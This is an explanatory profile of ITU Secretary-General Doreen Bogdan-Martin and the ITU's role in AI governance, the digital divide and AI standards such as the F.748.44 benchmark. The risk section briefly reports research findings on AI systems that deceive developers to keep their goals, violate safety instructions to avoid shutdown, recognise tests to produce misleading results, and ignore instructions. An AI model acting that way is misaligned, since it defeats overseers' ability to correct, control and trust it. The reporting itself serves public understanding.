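# Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ITU Secretary-General, on global AI governance and standards

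## Who is Doreen Bogdan-Martin, and what power does the ITU have over AI?

Doreen Bogdan-Martin (born 1966) is an American international civil servant who has headed the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, since January 2023. The ITU coordinates the world's use of radio frequencies, publishes technical standards for telecommunications and helps poorer countries build networks. Since 2017 it has also run AI for Good, a programme of meetings and projects on artificial intelligence. The programme's summit in Geneva has made the Secretary-General one of the UN's more visible voices on AI. Bogdan-Martin argues that countries should govern AI through dialogue open to every country, shared technical standards and wider access to the technology.

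Her office has less power over AI than her visibility might suggest. ITU member states can make binding rules on who uses which radio frequency, but they have not given the organization authority to regulate AI models. They have argued for years over whether, and how far, it should move beyond telecommunications.

### From Washington to Geneva

Bogdan-Martin started out in 1989 as a telecommunications specialist at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department. She has worked at the ITU since 1994. Her first post there was in the development bureau, which works with poorer countries. She went on to run the bureau's programme on regulatory reform and helped create an annual meeting for the world's telecommunication regulators. From 2008 she led the department for strategic planning and membership. In 2018 member states elected her to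 head the development bureau (Satellite Markets, *ITU Re-elects Zhao as Director-General, Bogdan-Martin Elected as Head of Development Bureau*, 2018), making her the first woman to hold an elected office at the ITU. She also helped found Giga, a project with the UN children's agency UNICEF that connects schools to the internet.

By the time AI reached the top of her agenda, Bogdan-Martin had spent most of three decades on the question of who has a connection. That partly explains why she tends to approach AI as a matter of access.

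The 2022 election for the top post drew unusual attention because it set an American against a Russian a few months after the invasion of Ukraine. Bogdan-Martin's opponent was Rashid Ismailov, whom the International Business Times described as Russia's former deputy telecoms minister. She won by 139 votes to 25, with 172 states present and voting in Bucharest (ITU, 2022). Industry officials had expected her to win but not by so much, according to Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022). She was the first American in the post since 1965 and the first woman to lead the organization, which was founded in 1865. During the campaign she had said that the ITU "must evolve and sometimes break from old ways" to stay relevant, a line the ITU repeated in its announcement.

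Four years later, on 12 November 2026, she won a second term in Doha. Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026) reports that she received 164 of 173 votes, with 83 needed to win. A candidate needs more than half of the valid votes, so a threshold of 83 implies that only 164 or 165 ballots were valid and that she ran, in effect, unopposed. Her result was ordinary for an incumbent: her predecessor, Houlin Zhao of China, took 176 of 178 votes when he stood alone for his second term in 2018. The vote suggests that no group of states wanted her out, but it is poor evidence of what they think about her views on AI.

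Her new term runs from January 2027 to the end of 2030 and will be her last, since the ITU allows only two. At her press conference, she named connectivity as her first priority, including service for the two billion people still offline, followed by "safe and resilient innovation" and reform of the ITU.

### What the ITU can and cannot do

The ITU began as a union of European states that wanted their telegraph lines to work together, and it became a UN specialized agency after the Second World War. It now has 194 member states and, by its own count, more than 1,000 members from industry and universities. Companies and universities take part in much of the technical work, but only states vote on treaties and elect the leadership.

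Member states set the ITU's policy, budget and mandate at the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years. A council of 48 states supervises the work between conferences. Three sectors, for radio, standards and development, carry out the work, and each has a bureau with its own director. Member states elect the three directors, the Secretary-General and a deputy by secret ballot, so the Secretary-General cannot choose who runs the standards bureau.

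The ITU's power is strongest in the radio sector. Radio signals cross borders, so a transmitter in one country can drown out a receiver in the next. Governments have dealt with this through the Radio Regulations, a treaty that, according to Wired-Gov's *New ITU leadership team in place*, harmonizes the use of spectrum and satellite orbits. A government that wants to put up a satellite network files its plans with the radio bureau, which checks them against the treaty and earlier filings. An entry in the international register then gives the network a claim to protection from interference.

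Even here the ITU depends on governments to act. When Iran complained that the satellite internet service Starlink was operating on its territory without permission, the ITU found in Iran's favour in October 2023 and again in March 2024. But it could not switch the terminals off, which was a matter for the company and the governments responsible for its satellites.

The ITU calls its technical standards Recommendations. Members of its standards sector develop and approve them, and nobody has to follow them unless a national law or a contract makes them binding.

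| Instrument | Who adopts it | Legal force | Bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution and Convention | Member states, at a Plenipotentiary Conference | Treaty | Set the ITU's purposes; no provisions on AI models |
| Radio Regulations | Member states, at world radio conferences | Treaty | Cover spectrum and orbits, which AI services use like any others |
| International Telecommunication Regulations | Member states, at a special treaty conference | Treaty, in two versions (1988 and 2012) with different parties | Cover international telecommunication services |
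| ITU-T Recommendations | Members of the standards sector | Voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding | Cover AI in networks, multimedia, security and other fields |
| Plenipotentiary resolutions | Member states, at a Plenipotentiary Conference | Direct the ITU's own work; no duties for companies | Include the ITU's AI mandate |

The ITU Secretary-General's remaining powers are those of a manager and a host. She runs the secretariat, legally represents the organization, proposes programmes and budgets to the member states, speaks in public and convenes meetings. In 2025, for instance, Bogdan-Martin ordered a review of all the ITU's AI activities to decide which to expand, keep or close. Neither she nor anyone else at the ITU can pass a rule, license an AI model or send inspectors into a laboratory.

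She also depends on others for funding. In 2026 the secretariat asked the ITU Council for more money for AI work. The EU's governments wanted budget discipline and zero nominal growth in the unit that determines what each state pays, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026).

### The summit

The ITU's convening power is most visible at the AI for Good Global Summit, which it launched in 2017 under Bogdan-Martin's predecessor, Zhao. The ITU organizes the summit with other UN agencies and Switzerland, and more than 50 UN bodies now support the wider programme. The summit includes technology demonstrations, start-up contests, governance sessions, and speeches by ministers and company executives. The ITU also runs related webinars, training and competitions year-round.

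The 2025 summit and a UN meeting on the information society held alongside it drew over 11,000 participants from 169 countries. The ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports over 12,000 participants from 177 countries for the same two events in 2026. Both figures combine the two events, so the summit's own audience is smaller. The summit cannot adopt binding rules. Like other big conferences, it lets people meet, helps projects find partners, and gives the host a say in what participants discuss.

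### The mandate on AI

The ITU's formal instructions on AI date from the same Bucharest conference that first elected Bogdan-Martin. Canada and the United States submitted one draft, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), and European governments submitted another. Delegates merged them into the ITU's Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022). Member states resolved that the ITU should act "within its mandate and core competencies". They told it to continue studies, information-sharing and training on AI that makes networks more efficient, and to foster the networks that others need to deploy AI.

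They also made the ITU Secretary-General responsible for coordinating the work across the bureaus, cooperating with other UN agencies through AI for Good, helping developing countries share advice, and reporting to the council every year.

It is a narrow text. It doesn't contain the words "risk", "safety", "ethics" or "regulation", and the closest phrase is "opportunities and challenges". The paragraphs with instructions for the ITU don't mention standards either, although setting standards is the ITU's oldest work. The standards sector filled that gap two years later with its own Resolution 101, which the ITU (2024) published after an assembly in New Delhi. Resolution 101 also limits the work to AI "in support of" telecommunications.

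The ITU's AI activities are much broader than Resolution 214 might suggest. In the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), Bogdan-Martin told the council that her review had found more than 100 AI activities, and that the ITU had finished or was working on over 470 AI standards and related publications. Many of these concern telecommunications, such as methods for predicting call quality or managing a 5G network. Others include a farming advice service in Lesotho, school AI clubs in five African countries, and standards for robots and for the identity of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).

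The report bases the programme on several ITU and UN resolutions, not on Resolution 214 alone, which is a fair but partial answer to the question of overreach. The UN General Assembly has also given the ITU tasks, including a share in the secretariat of the new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. And "AI related to telecommunications" can be read broadly, since nearly every AI service reaches its users over a network. But some governments worry about the ITU expanding its mandate through interpretation, and they did so long before AI came up.

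### Why states guard the remit

The older dispute is over who runs the internet. Engineers, companies and non-profit bodies run most of its core systems, including domain names and numerical addresses, and governments take part but don't have control. The United States, the EU and their allies want to keep it that way. Other governments have long wanted the ITU to do more of this work, because states hold the votes there.

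The dispute over the ITU's remit led to an open split in 2012, at a conference in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations. Only 89 of the 152 countries there signed the new text. The United States, Japan, Germany, India and the United Kingdom were among those that refused, chiefly over provisions on network security, spam and internet governance. The same argument arose over AI at the 2018 Plenipotentiary Conference, when developing countries asked the ITU to work on it and richer ones warned of mission creep.

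The disagreement was still unresolved before the 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference (PP-26). CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* lists proposals on domain name security, internet identifiers and the economics of connecting networks, and a dispute over whether to reopen the 2012 negotiations or abandon the review for good. The EU opposed a new treaty conference. It supported the ITU's role in AI "within its mandate", citing the AI for Good summits as its example.

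### What PP-26 decided

Governments sent PP-26 six proposals to amend Resolution 214. The consultant Anthony Rutkowski judged five of them modest in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. Those five came from the African and Arab groups, the European regulators' conference, Australia, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly. The sixth, from the United States, would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", deleted references to shared concerns and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. This description of the US proposal comes from Rutkowski, who wrote to oppose it.

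The US position is striking because Washington had helped write Resolution 214 only four years earlier. It had also nominated Bogdan-Martin for her second term, in a note that the ITU's *Candidatura al cargo de Secretaria General* reproduces. Her own government was content for her to lead the ITU while it tried to remove AI governance from the ITU's remit, so she does not necessarily speak for American policy.

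A resolution is also easier to rewrite than a treaty. The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) asked delegates to leave the ITU's Constitution and Convention unchanged, on the ground that "more dynamic mechanisms" could handle any change of direction. The AI mandate depends on one of those mechanisms, a resolution that comes up for renegotiation every four years.

The conference closed on 27 November 2026. The ITU's *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* (2026) announced "consensus on AI, digital resilience and lunar communications". The lunar resolution was the first that a Plenipotentiary Conference has passed on lunar exploration. According to CircleID, 179 of the 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the document containing what the conference adopted. Delegations sign the Final Acts as a whole, so neither number measures support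 for the AI text alone.

CircleID reports that the AI priorities include standards for security and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together) and building technical expertise in developing countries. If the revised resolution includes that language on standards, it goes further than the 2022 version. Including it would also mean that the United States accepted ITU work on AI standards, regardless of what happened to its ban on governance and ethics.

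The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on the closing day but restricted them to authorized users, and CircleID found nothing in the closing announcement on how delegates had settled the internet proposals. Until the ITU releases the text, outsiders cannot tell whether governments widened or narrowed Bogdan-Martin's mandate on AI for her second term.

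## Which AI risks does she consider most serious?

Bogdan-Martin's most constant worry about AI is that it will deepen inequality by benefiting people and countries that are already connected and leaving the others further behind. In July 2025 she went further and called the careless spread of AI a bigger risk than human extinction. A year later she said much more about losing control of AI and didn't repeat the ranking.

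### The early speeches

In July 2023, Bogdan-Martin gave her first AI for Good keynote as ITU Secretary-General. Bogdan-Martin (2023), in *AI for Good Global Summit*, imagined three versions of 2030, the deadline for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals on poverty, health, climate and other problems. In the best, AI has helped to cure diseases, raise crop yields and provide clean energy. In the worst, AI threatens millions of jobs, disinformation undermines trust, and unchecked development leads to unrest and geopolitical instability. In the third, AI brings breakthroughs in medicine and energy, but they mostly benefit wealthier countries, and power becomes concentrated. She blamed that outcome on people who "turned a blind eye" to digital divides.

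AI doesn't escape human control in any of the three. She raised that possibility separately, in a list of questions she said had no answers yet: whether to pause giant AI experiments (as a widely signed open letter had demanded that March), whether people would control AI more than it controlled them, and whether it would "help humanity, or destroy it". Writing about the same summit in *For the responsible and inclusive development of AI now*, she picked out inclusion, social inequalities, transparency and data as concerns.

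At the May 2024 summit she called her listeners "the AI generation", the people responsible for deciding how AI fits into human life. According to the automated transcript in Digital Watch's *Opening keynote* (2024), she said many people felt the genie was out of the bottle, and she wished for AI to rescue the development goals, for AI innovation to include everyone, and for AI systems to be safe, secure and trustworthy. The dangers she listed under safety were deepfakes and disinformation in a year with many elections, harm to young people's mental health, and weaker cybersecurity. She also said AI had moved a step closer to human level, but she did not present this as a reason to worry about control.

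### The 2025 ranking

Bogdan-Martin opened the July 2025 summit by acknowledging other people's fears of environmental damage, mass job losses and "existential threats". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025), she then said the biggest risk is the race to put AI everywhere before anyone understands well enough what that will do to people and the planet, not "AI eliminating the human race".

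To support this, she cited harms that she said people could already observe. Users mistake a large language model's fluent text for actual meaning, come to depend on AI emotionally or in their work, and hand over important decisions to systems that only seem human.

There is good evidence for at least the first two. A year later, a UN panel of 40 experts who assess evidence for governments published its first findings in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel explained that language models learn patterns in text, so they produce fluent sentences more easily than true ones, and that users often treat a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. This matters because reportedly one in four chatbot conversations touches on health or wellness. The panel also linked chatbots that agree with whatever a user believes to several severe mental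 health incidents, including deaths.

She also warned that AI prototypes had learned in tests to deceive their developers to preserve their own objectives, which she called "a chilling reminder" of the stakes if people build systems "that we can't fully control". She named no study, but the description fits experiments that Apollo Research and Anthropic published in December 2024, in which some models lied or feigned obedience when their goals conflicted with their developers' plans. In 2026, the United Nations panel found that AI systems in laboratories had violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. It also found that leading models were getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results, which means developers can't treat a good test result as proof of good behaviour.

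The last risk Bogdan-Martin raised, and the one that "keeps me up at night", was leaving the most vulnerable people further behind. She argued that the AI generation should worry less about who builds the most powerful model first and more about whether AI works for everyone. To address this, she proposed training, governance that includes every country, and shared technical standards.

### Control moves to the centre in 2026

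Bogdan-Martin mentioned loss of control briefly in the 2025 speech and made it the theme of her keynote on 8 July 2026, *Together for AI for Good* (Bogdan-Martin, 2026). She spoke mainly about AI agents, which she said might soon edit their own code and build further agents "with little or no human oversight". She added that "some warn" the next AI system could be the last one humanity is able to control, but she neither endorsed nor disputed that warning.

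Bogdan-Martin replied that technology has agency only if people decide to give it, and argued that people should therefore keep deciding whether, when and how AI acts on their behalf. That is sensible advice for a hospital or ministry considering an AI agent, but it doesn't answer the technical worry. The United Nations panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that evidence is accumulating of agents violating their instructions. If an agent can ignore the limits its owner sets, the owner may have little control beyond the decision to switch it on. Bogdan-Martin also proposed giving agents verifiable identities, which would help people work out whose agent they are dealing with, though an agent with a valid identity can still misbehave.

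She also repeated all her older concerns. She said developed countries were adopting AI more than twice as fast as the developing world, and she mentioned disrupted workforces, as she had in some form in 2023 and 2025. She has never put a number on job losses in these keynotes, which is probably wise because the studies the panel reviewed had mixed results. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel took this contrast as evidence that a country's institutions shape how AI affects its workers.

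In an interview with GZERO Media (2026) at the 2026 summit, Bogdan-Martin said that "the warnings around artificial intelligence are real" and that the opportunities were too. The conversation covered jobs, unequal access, trust and security. Her remark differs in emphasis from her earlier statement to an audience that extinction is not the biggest risk, but it is not enough to show that she has changed her mind.

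### Does the ranking hold up?

Whether the claim holds depends on what she meant by "biggest", which she didn't say. If she meant the most likely harm, the claim is well supported, because careless deployment is already hurting people, while extinction is a forecast. It also holds if she meant the most urgent, in the sense that victims need help now. If she meant the most severe, the claim is plainly wrong, because no harm is worse than extinction.

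Risk analysts normally rank risks by multiplying likelihood by severity. Ranking extinction from AI this way requires an estimate of its probability, which Bogdan-Martin has never given. With roughly eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion can rank extinction low, but someone who thinks it is one in twenty can't.

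The comparison is also flawed because extinction is an outcome, while the race to embed AI is a process that might lead to it. If companies and governments give important jobs to systems they don't understand, and some of those systems deceive their developers, the race she describes could end in a loss of control. Her remark about systems "that we can't fully control" suggests that she saw the connection, even though her comparison treats the two as competing risks.

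The United Nations Scientific Panel didn't rank the risks, but it included the extreme ones in its executive summary. It wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its examples included loss of control and malicious use by novices in fields such as biotechnology and cybersecurity. One of its chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was blunter in a United Nations press release (2026), saying that science can't currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Johnson's news report, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, attributes those words to the whole panel, but they are Bengio's.

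Bengio has not said in these statements that loss of control is the most serious risk. Other researchers, the best known being Eliezer Yudkowsky, do rank it first, mainly because the mistake would be permanent. A country that deploys a bad welfare algorithm can withdraw it and compensate people, but nobody could do the same after losing control of a system more capable than its makers.

The best argument for Bogdan-Martin's view rests on the ITU's membership. Most member states will never train a frontier model, and according to the panel most can't assess one. They can decide whether to put AI into their schools, clinics and benefit offices, and on what conditions. A speech about the dangers of thoughtless adoption gives their ministers something they can act on right away, which a speech about superintelligence mostly doesn't. The ITU also has no power to stop a laboratory. Some of the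 work would help against both kinds of danger, since regulators who know how to test a diagnostic tool, or who collect reports of AI accidents, are better prepared for more capable systems.

The weakness of this case is that it relies on harms people can already see. The panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time they have it. An official who always prioritizes the best-documented harm will respond late to any harm that arises suddenly.

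Her ranking is also in tension with her own programme. If the great danger is a rush to put AI everywhere before people understand it, a campaign to bring AI to more people faster could add to that danger. She would presumably reply that this is why training comes first. The AI Skills Coalition, an ITU platform that she says now offers more than 200 courses, is consistent with that reply. But the platform succeeds only if people understand AI better, and the number of courses doesn't measure that.

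### How big is the divide?

Bogdan-Martin told the 2025 summit that 2.6 billion people had "never, ever connected". The number was the ITU's first estimate of how many people were offline in 2024, and the newest available when she spoke. But in the ITU's surveys, "offline" usually means not having used the internet in the past three months, so the total includes some people who have been online before.

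The ITU also revises its estimates as better data come in. ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) cut the 2024 figure to 2.3 billion, and the ITU (2026) later trimmed the 2025 figure.

| Year | People offline, as she put it at the summit | ITU's first estimate for that year | ITU's revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6 billion | 2.6 billion | 2.3 billion |
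| 2025 | 2.6 billion ("never, ever connected") | 2.2 billion | 2.1 billion |
| 2026 | 2.2 billion | 2 billion | None yet |

On current estimates, her 2025 figure was about half a billion too high, though she could not have known that. Roughly half of the apparent fall from 2.6 billion to 2 billion comes from revised estimates, and the rest from people going online. The gap between rich and poor countries is still large, with 93% of people using the internet in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones.

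Most people who are still offline live within reach of a mobile broadband network. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), from the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, reports that in 2024 networks covered 96% of the world's population and 58% used mobile internet on their own device. Another 38% lived within coverage but didn't use mobile internet (the usage gap), and only 4% lived outside coverage (the coverage gap). The usage gap is widest in Africa, at 64%, according to GSMA's *Africa's Digital Progress Accelerates* (2026), although networks cover 92% of the population there.

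GSMA counts about 3.4 billion people as unconnected in its latest report, far more than the ITU does, mainly because it counts only mobile internet use on a person's own device. Someone who borrows a phone or goes online at a library is connected by the ITU's definition but not by GSMA's.

New masts would do little for people in the usage gap. The biggest barrier in the poorer countries that GSMA (2026) surveyed is the price of a handset, followed by a lack of digital skills. At the end of 2025, a basic internet phone cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of an average month's income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. AI is now making phones even less affordable for these people, before they have had any benefit from it, because data centres have driven up demand for memory chips. The price of memory more than doubled in the half-year to early 2026 and rose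 another 80 to 90% in the second quarter. GSMA represents network operators and has an interest in blaming chip makers, but memory prices are easy to check.

The AI divide is a separate problem, and more connections would not close it. As evidence of the divide, Bogdan-Martin said in 2025 that only 32 countries had AI computing power while more than 150 had none, crediting unnamed researchers who had mapped AI data centres. The count is based on where the machines are located. It is a poor measure of who can use them, because a company in a country without any can rent computing power from abroad. It also doesn't show how unevenly computing power is distributed among the 32. The United Nations panel reported that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries. Developers in those two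 countries produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025.

Her other statistic, from the keynote, was that 85% of respondents to a survey of the ITU's membership had no AI policy or strategy. UN News' *UN summit confronts AI’s dawn of wonders and warnings* (2025) reported this as 85% of countries. Bogdan-Martin dropped the qualifier herself in an interview that week, saying "85% don't have an AI strategy", as quoted in GZERO Media's *AI for Good depends on global cooperation, says ITU's Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2025). The figure may not hold for the whole membership, because members without a policy may have been more or less likely to reply. Still, she is right that many countries lack a strategy. The panel, drawing on figures from the UN's trade and development body, put the share of developing countries with a national AI strategy at less than a third and counted 118 countries that take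 no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

In the panel's view, the AI divide concerns both access to AI and the ability to influence how it develops. A country may have fast networks and cheap phones and still depend on foreign models that it can't inspect or adapt. Bogdan-Martin covers both problems in her speeches, but she often moves from the number of people offline to the concentration of AI as though they were the same problem.

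### The livestock app

In her 2025 keynote, she illustrated the difference with an app in West Africa that was supposed to diagnose sick livestock from photographs. Its developers had trained it on foreign breeds, it kept getting the diagnosis wrong, and the smallholder farmers stopped using it.

An image recognition model learns which visual features tend to go with each label in its training pictures. If all the cattle in those pictures have a certain build and coat, the model cannot learn what a healthy animal of another breed looks like. It may mistake a normal feature of the local breed for a symptom, or miss a symptom that looks different in that breed. The model can still score very well on test photographs of the foreign breeds it was trained on, so the developers may not learn of the problem until a farmer notices it.

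These farmers had the app and tried it, so they were in neither the coverage gap nor the usage gap, but nobody had tested it on their animals. Bogdan-Martin used the story to argue for governance that reflects local needs, and it does support modest measures, such as requiring local trials before a ministry recommends a tool. However, she didn't name the app or the country, so nobody can check how often the app failed or whether the farmers had other reasons to give up on it.

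In 2026 she gave a similar example with higher stakes. A pregnant woman who asks a chatbot in English about swollen legs would probably get a warning about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication. A woman who asks in Kiswahili might be told there is nothing to worry about. The example was hypothetical, but the United Nations panel confirmed that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. This example connects her two themes most convincingly, because people on the disadvantaged side of the AI divide may get both less use out of AI and a less safe version of it.

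In India, by contrast, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The panel credited this success to combining the software with an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment.

### AI's environmental cost

Bogdan-Martin has included the environment in her account of AI risk since the bleak scenario of 2023, usually as a minor part. In July 2026 she put it first in her list of AI's challenges and said that electricity use was on track to more than double by 2030. The best-known projection of that kind, from the International Energy Agency, covers all data centres, including the many that do work unrelated to AI. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance that week, Johnson reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that data centres could use more electricity by 2030 than all but five countries.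 He asked every major AI company to publish its carbon, water and land footprint and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030.

Bogdan-Martin's main initiative on AI's environmental impact is the Antalya AI Pledge, which the ITU (2026) and the Turkish presidency of the COP31 climate conference launched on 16 November 2026. Governments, companies, research institutions and civil society groups can sign it. Signatories commit to cleaner power and more efficient use of energy and water, to responsible design and purchasing (including the reuse of hardware), to assessing and reporting AI's environmental impact, and to more money and infrastructure for climate uses of AI in poorer countries.

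The pledge requires less than Guterres asked for. Signatories promise to increase their use of low- and zero-emission energy, but the ITU's outline sets no common target or date, and the ITU announced no penalty for those who fall short. The reporting may be more useful. Companies have measured AI's footprint in different ways, which makes their claims hard to compare. In February 2026 the ITU published guidelines for assessing the footprint, and if signatories use the same method, outsiders can at least see who is improving. The organisers plan to track progress at each annual climate conference until 2030.

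## Why does she put technical standards at the centre, and what can they do?

The footprint guidelines are a small example of what Bogdan-Martin wants from technical standards. Governments and companies can agree that AI should be cleaner, safer or fairer, but nobody can check their progress until they agree on how to measure it. She also has an institutional reason to make this case, since the ITU's members can write AI standards without first negotiating a treaty.

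### A shared technical language

Bogdan-Martin made her fullest case for standards in the July 2025 keynote. UN member states had already agreed on principles in the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, two non-binding texts adopted together in 2024. According to Digital Watch's transcript, she argued that putting those principles into practice also requires "shared technical language", and noted that the word "standards" appears 16 times in the two texts. She said standards turn agreed values into systems that work together, cost less because companies can produce them at scale, and have fairness and safety built in, which leads to trust. She rejected the complaint that standards constrain innovation and called them the foundation of meaningful progress.

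By February 2026, Bogdan-Martin had summed up her programme as three Ss: standards, skills and solutions. In *Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit*, addressed to leaders at a working lunch in New Delhi, Bogdan-Martin (2026) said these would decide whether AI creates opportunity or new divisions. Without shared standards, she expected fragmentation, uncertainty and unequal access. By skills she meant people's ability to use and shape AI, and by solutions she meant AI that makes a real difference in fields such as education and health care. The three depend on each other. For example, a standard for testing a diagnostic tool does little for a health ministry that has nobody who can run the test.

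Her argument is strongest on interoperability. Engineers can check whether two phone networks exchange calls, and both operators gain when they do. Common interfaces also help innovation, since a start-up that uses them doesn't have to negotiate separately with every platform.

Fairness is harder to standardize. Two governments can sign the same declaration on fair AI and still disagree about whether a lending model should approve equal shares of every ethnic group or hold every applicant to the same risk threshold. If repayment rates differ between groups, a model generally can't do both. A standard can define each measure precisely, but someone has to choose between them, and the engineers who do so settle a question the declaration left open.

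### How the ITU makes a standard

An ITU-T Recommendation begins with a contribution, which ITU's *Standards development* describes as a member's written input to a study group. Members usually use contributions to suggest a new topic, a draft, or a change to an existing text. In September 2025, for example, three Chinese organizations proposed a standard for measuring how quickly an AI service responds. They were the State Grid Corporation, Zhejiang Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute. Their proposal became ITU's *Performance evaluation methods for large language model inference service* (2025).

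The standards sector has ten study groups, according to an ITU presentation (2025). Study Group 21, on multimedia, handles many of the AI texts, and Study Group 17 works on security. Volunteer editors from the membership write a draft and revise it at meetings until the group reaches consensus. In training slides, the ITU (2023) tells study group leaders to avoid votes, in which only member states may take part.

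Approval then follows one of two main routes. Texts with policy or regulatory consequences go through a traditional process in which the ITU formally consults governments. Technical texts take a faster route, which ITU's *About AAP* explains. If members object during the last call for comments, experts try to resolve the objections. They can then open a further review, normally of three weeks, or return the draft to the study group. The study group can also move a draft to the traditional process.

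Recommendation F.748.44, on benchmarks for foundation models, took the fast route. Foundation models are large AI models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks.

| Step | What happens | F.748.44 |
|---|---|---|
| New work item | Members agree to start work and name editors | June 2024 |
| Consent | The study group judges the draft ready for approval | 24 January 2025 |
| Last call | Member states and companies may comment, normally for four weeks | No changes |
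| Approval | The draft becomes a Recommendation | 16 March 2025 |

The whole process took less than nine months. The ITU's approval record lists the draft as approved exactly as it stood in the last call, without even typographical corrections.

### How a voluntary text gains force

In telecommunications, companies follow most ITU Recommendations voluntarily. The ITU attributes this to the Recommendations' quality and to networks needing them to connect. If an operator ignores them, its customers can't reach people on other networks. Similarly, a phone would be hard to sell if it couldn't play H.264, a video format developed jointly by the ITU, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission).

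A benchmark has no such built-in enforcement. A developer who doesn't use F.748.44 can still release a chatbot that works well, so any pressure to use the standard has to come from somewhere else.

Governments can supply it through regulation. The ITU notes that a country can adopt a Recommendation in national law. A regulator could then require developers to report their results by that method. In a related approach, the EU's AI Act presumes that companies following designated European standards meet the matching legal requirements. European bodies produce those standards, so an ITU text would give a company that presumption only if those bodies adopted it.

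Procurement is quicker, because it needs no new law. A ministry can write a standard into a tender, and any company that wants the contract must comply. Trade rules also add some pressure, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade generally requires governments to base technical rules for goods on relevant international standards, where suitable ones exist. A household robot is clearly a good, but a chatbot used over the internet is more likely to count as a service, which the agreement doesn't cover.

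Customers and lenders also give companies reasons to adopt standards. Philippe Metzger, the head of the IEC, says in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that international standards give a company credibility and access to markets, and make it "more bankable". Frontier developers do respond to this kind of pressure. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification under an ISO and IEC standard for managing AI, although no law required it. But the certificate covers the company's procedures, which an auditor can approve without showing that any particular model is safe.

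### What F.748.44 tests

ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) presents the F.748.44 standard as a way to make evaluations consistent and comparable, so that developers can improve their models and users can choose between them. Buyers find it hard to compare models because developers often select the tests they publish and the conditions under which they run them.

The standard covers what to test, what kind of questions to use and how to score the answers. Its table of contents lists requirements for understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* describes how a tester starts with abilities such as reasoning, then assembles multiple-choice and open-ended questions at several levels of difficulty. Software can mark the multiple-choice answers, while people may have to judge an essay or a summary.

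Stokel-Walker reports that CAICT leads the push to put the standard to use. The ITU's work programme lists the standard's four editors, Xu Han, Sun Li, Yuntao Wang and Qing Liu, but not their employers. Yuntao Wang is almost certainly the CAICT official of that name who now chairs the ITU's group on AI in robots.

The plan is to build a testing system on the standard. Its backers describe the system as global public infrastructure for AI evaluation. The standard would supply the common method, and the system would supply the questions, software and results. At the July 2026 summit, the backers launched an international initiative to develop this together, which was more an invitation to take part than the opening of a finished service. The programme for a workshop on the subject, reproduced in Future Ethics' *UN AI for Good 2026* (2026), described the event as "an open, exploratory discussion".

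A test's usefulness will depend largely on who writes the questions and who can see them. Public questions make the test easier for outsiders to check, but they often end up in training data, and a model trained on the answers will score well without being more capable. Keeping the questions secret avoids this problem, but then everyone has to trust the institution that holds them.

A good score under F.748.44 would be weak evidence that a model is safe, because safety is not one of the six headings. Reliability and robustness have some bearing on safety, since a model that changes its medical advice when a patient rephrases the question is dangerous in a clinic. But a model could do well on all six and still help a user make a weapon, leak personal data or resist being switched off. A high score for reasoning might be a reason for more caution, because a more capable model can do more damage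 if someone misuses it.

*TrustGen*, a broader test of the trustworthiness of generative models, covers more than 25 dimensions, including truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy and machine ethics, and its developers used it on 39 models. The ITU has broadened its own criteria too. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* (2026) reports that a second Recommendation, F.748.77 of December 2025, sets a general framework that includes security. China, whose institutions lead the ITU's benchmark work, evidently wants something more specific for its own market. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported in July that the authorities had started building a separate safety benchmark to address data leaks and false outputs, among other risks.

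There may be no good method to standardize yet for the most serious risks. The UN's Scientific Panel found no solid framework for evaluating several AI agents working together and almost no studies that follow systems over time, according to IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026). A committee can write down a method that researchers already trust, but it can't make up for missing research by reaching consensus. The panel also found that models increasingly recognise tests, which is a further problem because a standardized test is fairly easy to recognise.

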